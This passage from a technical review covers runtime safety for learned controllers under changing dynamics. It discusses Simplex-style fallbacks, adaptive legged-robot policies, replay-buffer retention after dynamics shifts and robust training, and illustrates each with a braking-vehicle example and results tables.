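For the braking vehicle, the fallback is a rule that brakes fully. On dry road it can stop the vehicle in time if the obstacle is at least v²/12 away, which is 12 m at 12 m/s. Suppose the learned policy keeps cruising at that speed. At 12.6 m from the obstacle, one more step of cruising would bring the vehicle to 11.4 m, too close to stop in time, so the decision module rejects that action. The fallback brakes instead, and the vehicle stops 0.6 m from the obstacle.

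This guarantee doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, which is the main attraction of the design. However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and only if the fallback and the decision module both run correctly.

Safety filters and blending designs are smoother alternatives to a hard switch. A safety filter changes the proposed action as little as possible, and a blending design shifts control gradually to the fallback. Jäger and colleagues chose a hard switch because filters can toggle rapidly near the safety boundary and need an optimisation at every step, while blended controllers are hard to verify.

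### When the fallback assumes the old dynamics

On the wet road, the same fallback fails. The decision module still uses the dry-road rule, so it does not brake until the obstacle is 12.6 m away, and the vehicle hits it at 8.3 m/s. With a policy that braked at 15 m, the vehicle would still have hit it, but at 7.3 m/s.

Jäger and colleagues measured how this kind of mismatch affects a certified fallback. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. To simulate a worst-case learned controller, they reversed its steering for a few seconds. They also varied how far ahead the decision module predicted; a longer prediction makes it switch to the fallback earlier. The table gives the range of the largest deviations from the path across their settings.

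| Prediction | Simulator with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 1.8 to 3.3 m | 5.4 to 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.0 to 1.2 m | 1.3 to 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.7 to 0.8 m | 0.6 to 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.4 to 0.5 m | 0.4 to 0.7 m |

In 4,000 simulated runs with exactly the dynamics the certificate assumed, a one-step prediction was enough, and the largest deviation was 0.98 m. On the real robot, the same setting allowed deviations of more than 11 m. Only the longest prediction kept every configuration within the limit. The researchers tuned this extra time by experiment, so it is not proven to be enough on floors more slippery than the ones they tried. They propose including wheel slip and actuator delays in the offline analysis instead.

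Predicting 0.6 seconds ahead, the system then supervised a neural network that had learned to drive from human demonstrations. In three runs on an outdoor track, the fallback took over about once per run for roughly a second, and the largest deviation was 0.41 m. The decision module took 0.03 milliseconds per step on average. The results are encouraging, but the analysis covers only two state variables, distance from the path and heading error, and Jäger and colleagues leave larger systems to future work.

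Their method also suggests how to connect a dynamics monitor to a fallback. They compute a separate recoverable region for each range of path curvature, and in operation the state must lie in the regions for every curvature the robot may meet during a recovery. An engineer could do the same with grip, so that the vehicle uses the dry-road rule (12 m at 12 m/s) until the monitor raises an alarm and the wet-road rule (24 m) afterwards. The first hard stop on the wet road would still be unprotected unless a brake test came first.

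After a dynamics alarm, the restriction on the learned policy should stay in place until a test or a repair shows that the dynamics are normal again. Simplex returns control to the learned policy when the *state* is safe, which is not enough here. A vehicle stopped on a wet road is in a safe state, but if the learned policy then resumes at 12 m/s, the vehicle will hit the next obstacle.

Other designs update the fallback itself. *SL1-Simplex* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2020) stores models of dry, wet, snowy and icy roads in a car's fallback controller. The fallback takes over when the estimated error of the car's model grows too large or the car leaves its safe range of speed and wheel slip. If no stored model fits, the system learns a new one from the latest data. The learning runs all the time, because a car that started to collect data only after the switch could lose control while collecting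 it. The design assumes that the car's sensors identify the road accurately, which the braking vehicle's sensors can't do.

*Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed fallbacks are unreliable when the environment differs greatly from the model used to design them. The paper's four-legged robot keeps learning, and its fallback takes over when the error in speed or body height reaches 70% of the safety limit. This leaves a margin for delays in sensing, computing and movement. At each takeover, the system recomputes the fallback from a physics model and the latest sensor readings.

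The equations update only the robot's orientation. They treat the effect of ice or a heavy load as a leftover error, which the proof assumes to be small. In simulation, the fallback alone finished the course in 59 seconds, while the trained system finished in 45 seconds and used 24% less energy. The results table has one run per trained model, and there were no tests on a real robot.

### Policies that adapt while they run

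An adaptive policy can change its behaviour without any alarm. Much of this work follows Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Ashish Kumar, Zipeng Fu, Deepak Pathak and Jitendra Malik introduced for legged robots in 2021. The policy is trained in a simulator, where the true load, friction and motor strength are known. One network compresses these quantities into a short list of numbers, the hidden context, which the policy receives along with its usual inputs. A second network then learns to estimate the context from the robot's recent movements and commands. On the real robot, where the true quantities are unknown, the policy uses this estimate.

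For the braking vehicle, the estimate would come from recent speeds and brake commands, the same evidence the monitor has, but an adaptive policy can act on it sooner. If one road in 100 is wet, three average steps of full braking on a wet road raise the probability of a wet road to about 80%. The policy could already take some account of the risk at that point, while a CUSUM alarm with a threshold of 11.5 would not yet have gone off. Acting sooner does not help in the emergency stop, because the brakes are already fully applied. While the vehicle brakes gently, the estimate gives no information about grip.

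Legged robots have more freedom to compensate. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot suddenly had to carry a 5 kg load or lost most of the range of motion in one front leg. Without adaptation, it typically fell soon after. With the adaptive policy, it lowered its body, kept its feet on the ground for longer and walked on, though it occasionally failed in the most extreme settings. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) tests power loss in single joints. The robot often switched to walking on three legs after a knee failure, and it could climb stairs with an unpowered hip joint. Its policy uses only the last three observations.

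*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison. It tests a two-legged robot of about 19 kg carrying a 15 kg load and, separately, walking on a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. Several of the methods use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical properties during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. The table gives the share of 10-second walking segments that the robot completed in simulation without a failure, averaged over three training runs.

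| Method | What it learns from | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | Loads up to 3 kg, friction from 0.4 to 1.2 | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomisation | Loads up to 20 kg, friction from 0.05 to 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | The wide range, plus recent motion | 70% | 95% |
| System identification | A simulator with load and friction fitted to 30 minutes of data | 96% | 0% |
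| Retraining in a learned model | The narrow range, then 30 minutes of data | 97% | 99% |

Rapid Motor Adaptation did far better than wide randomisation with the same training range, so most of its success came from using recent motion. Its result with the 15 kg load still varied widely between training runs, although that load is well inside the training range. The last two methods had the advantage of half an hour of data from the changed robot, but system identification still failed on the slippery floor because it estimated the friction at 0.89 instead of 0.25.

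### Relearning after a change

Dai and colleagues, whose method is in the last row, collect 30 minutes of movement under the new conditions, using 20 slightly different policies. They refit a dynamics model to these data and then retrain the policy inside the model, without further trials on the robot.

The variety of policies used to collect data matters. A model trained on data from only one policy predicted steady walking for another policy that in fact collapsed at once. With the data fixed at 40,000 transitions, increasing the number of data-collecting policies from 1 to 320 raised the normalised return from 0.15 to 0.90. Errors also build up in long imagined runs. The retrained policy succeeded on the slippery floor 94% of the time when each imagined run lasted 2 seconds, but 13% of the time when each lasted 20 seconds.

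On the real robot, the retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on an oiled floor. The original policy failed all five trials in each condition. But retraining requires data that the robot must first collect in the conditions where it falls under its original policy. Dai and colleagues name safer data collection as their next goal. For the braking vehicle, collecting half an hour of hard braking on a wet road would take 450 stops from 12 m/s.

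*SHOES* (2026) limits what can go wrong during relearning. After a robot puts on shoes, the method freezes the original policy and trains only small added modules on the robot. These modules initially have no effect, so the robot starts with its existing behaviour.

Agents that keep learning after deployment face a different problem, because they train on a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, and after a change most of those transitions describe the old dynamics. Yang, whose detector monitors the loss of the agent's world model, compared three ways to continue after a change: keep training on everything, start a new dynamics model, or keep the model but discard all but the newest 10,000 of about 150,000 stored transitions. The table gives the average return of a simulated walking robot over three runs.

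| Change | Frames since the change | Continued training | Fresh dynamics model | Old data discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000 to 90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motors at half strength | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motors at half strength | 30,000 to 90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Return never recovered with continued training. A fresh model eventually caught up with discarding data, and the late difference between the two methods was within the variation between runs. Over the first 30,000 frames, however, the fresh model's return was about 150 points lower under doubled gravity and 95 points lower with weakened motors. In most of the experiments, Yang triggered the response at the known time of the change. When the detector triggered it under doubled gravity, the late return was about 203 points higher than with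 continued training.

None of the three is a quick repair. At ten steps per second, 30,000 steps take 50 minutes, and a real robot would often fall during that time. Even the best late return is only about half of what the agent earned before the change, roughly 900, though doubled gravity may make the old level unreachable.

When the change was milder, with gravity at 1.5 times normal, discarding old data hurt performance. The agent that kept all its data recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded its old data levelled off at about 716.

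Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain when old data help. Suppose an engineer estimates one physical quantity from n_o old measurements and n_f new ones, each with noise variance σ², and the change has shifted the quantity by M. The best weight for the old average is

β = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_f)

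The vehicle might have 100 full-braking steps from 100 dry stops and 10 new steps, with the usual scatter of 0.15 m/s. If nothing has changed, the old data should get 91% of the weight. They should get 37% after a 10% loss of grip, which shifts each step by 0.06 m/s, and 2% on the wet road. A change makes the old data biased, but they are still plentiful, so discarding them helps only when the bias is large.

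The experiments support this. The table shows the average return over five runs for an agent trained on all its data, on only the newest 10,000 transitions, or on a deliberately varied mix of old and new transitions.

| Change | All data | Newest 10,000 | Varied mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Half strength, on and off | 481 | 290 | 484 |
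| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Old data become useful again each time the old dynamics return. A wet road dries, so a vehicle that discarded its dry-road data after every shower would have to relearn how to drive on dry roads each time. Worn brake pads don't recover, so data from before the wear will be misleading until someone replaces the pads.

A test based on how strongly each joint responds to its commands detected the permanent loss of motor strength in all five runs, one episode after it happened. The rule that then decided whether to discard old data chose the better option in only three of the five. The rule also needed the whole recording, so it can't yet run live. The varied mix needed no alarm and did as well as or better than the newest data in every row, though it lost 120 points when nothing had changed.

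### Training for a range of dynamics instead

If a policy can handle every road it will meet, nobody needs an alarm. Domain randomisation aims for this by training on many simulated roads. Robust Markov decision processes, which Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui worked out in 2005, give the idea a mathematical form. Instead of one transition model, the designer specifies a set U(s,a) of possible next-state distributions for each state and action. The policy then maximises the value under the worst of them:

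V(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ · min_{P in U(s,a)} Σ_{s'} P(s') V(s') ]

Randomisation and worst-case training both prepare a policy for a range of dynamics, but they can produce different policies. Suppose one training run in 200 has a wet road, where a car collides at 12 m/s but not at 8.5 m/s. A collision loses 100 points, and driving at the lower speed loses 1 point per run because the run takes longer. A policy that can't tell the roads apart loses 0.5 points per run on average if it drives fast and 1 point if it drives slowly. Randomisation, which trains for the best average, therefore produces the fast policy, which collides on every wet road even though it trained on them. Worst-case training produces the slow policy. Engineers who use randomisation can correct this by simulating wet roads more often than they occur.

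The worst-case approach can be too cautious. The usual solution method lets the worst distribution differ for every state and action, so it guards against combinations that can't occur, such as a road that is slippery when the vehicle brakes and grippy when it accelerates towards the obstacle.

Robust training helps, as the noise tests in *Robust Gymnasium* showed. It would also protect the vehicle during its first stop on a wet road, which no monitor can do.

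This approach reduces performance. A vehicle that always drives at 8.5 m/s takes 41% longer for every trip, including the great majority on dry roads. Dai and colleagues found a more extreme case. Their policy trained with wide randomisation learned to walk on its knees in a deep crouch, which kept it stable across the whole range. They counted this as a failure, so the 0% in their results reflects a useless gait more than falls. *SHOES* adds that a wider range increases the resources needed for modelling and training.

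Robust training also covers only a limited range of conditions. The policy with narrow randomisation was trained with loads of up to 3 kg and almost always failed with 15 kg. If the slow vehicle meets ice that allows only 1 m/s² of braking, it hits the obstacle at 6.5 m/s. A monitor can still detect that the ice is outside the training range, even if it can't prevent the first accident. After robust training, the monitor therefore has to detect conditions beyond the edge of the training range, and ordinary wet roads no longer need an alarm.

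Continuous adaptation reduces the performance lost by training on a wide range of dynamics, as the gap between wide randomisation and Rapid Motor Adaptation shows. It may well be enough without an alarm when the machine has force to spare and a failed attempt does little harm. But a failure rate of 5% per segment on the slippery floor, let alone 30% with the load, would be far too high for a vehicle with passengers. When failure has serious consequences, the adaptive policy needs a fallback and a rule for when to use it, such as Nguyen and Huynh's deploy-or-abstain test.

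### Faults that adaptation hides

Adaptation can also make a worsening fault harder to notice, as it did on the X-15. A four-legged robot that walks well on three legs has no spare leg left if another fails. The recent locomotion studies offer little evidence on whether operators would notice such damage, because they mostly measure how well the robot walks.

Suppose the vehicle's brake servo weakens to 60% of its strength and an adaptive controller compensates. A gentle stop at 3 m/s² now takes 83% of the full command instead of half. Passengers don't notice the change, and a monitor that measures only speed doesn't detect it. But in an emergency, the brakes can deliver at most 3.6 m/s², so the vehicle hits the obstacle at 6 m/s.

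The fault is still visible in the commands, however. A dynamics model that takes the command as an input predicts that the vehicle will lose 0.5 m/s per step, but the vehicle loses only 0.3. The monitor should therefore use the command after the adaptation has changed it. An engineer can also log the controller's estimate of the servo's strength and raise an alarm when it drops below 80%, the edge of the tolerated range. That alarm can come during ordinary gentle stops, days before the vehicle needs its full brakes.
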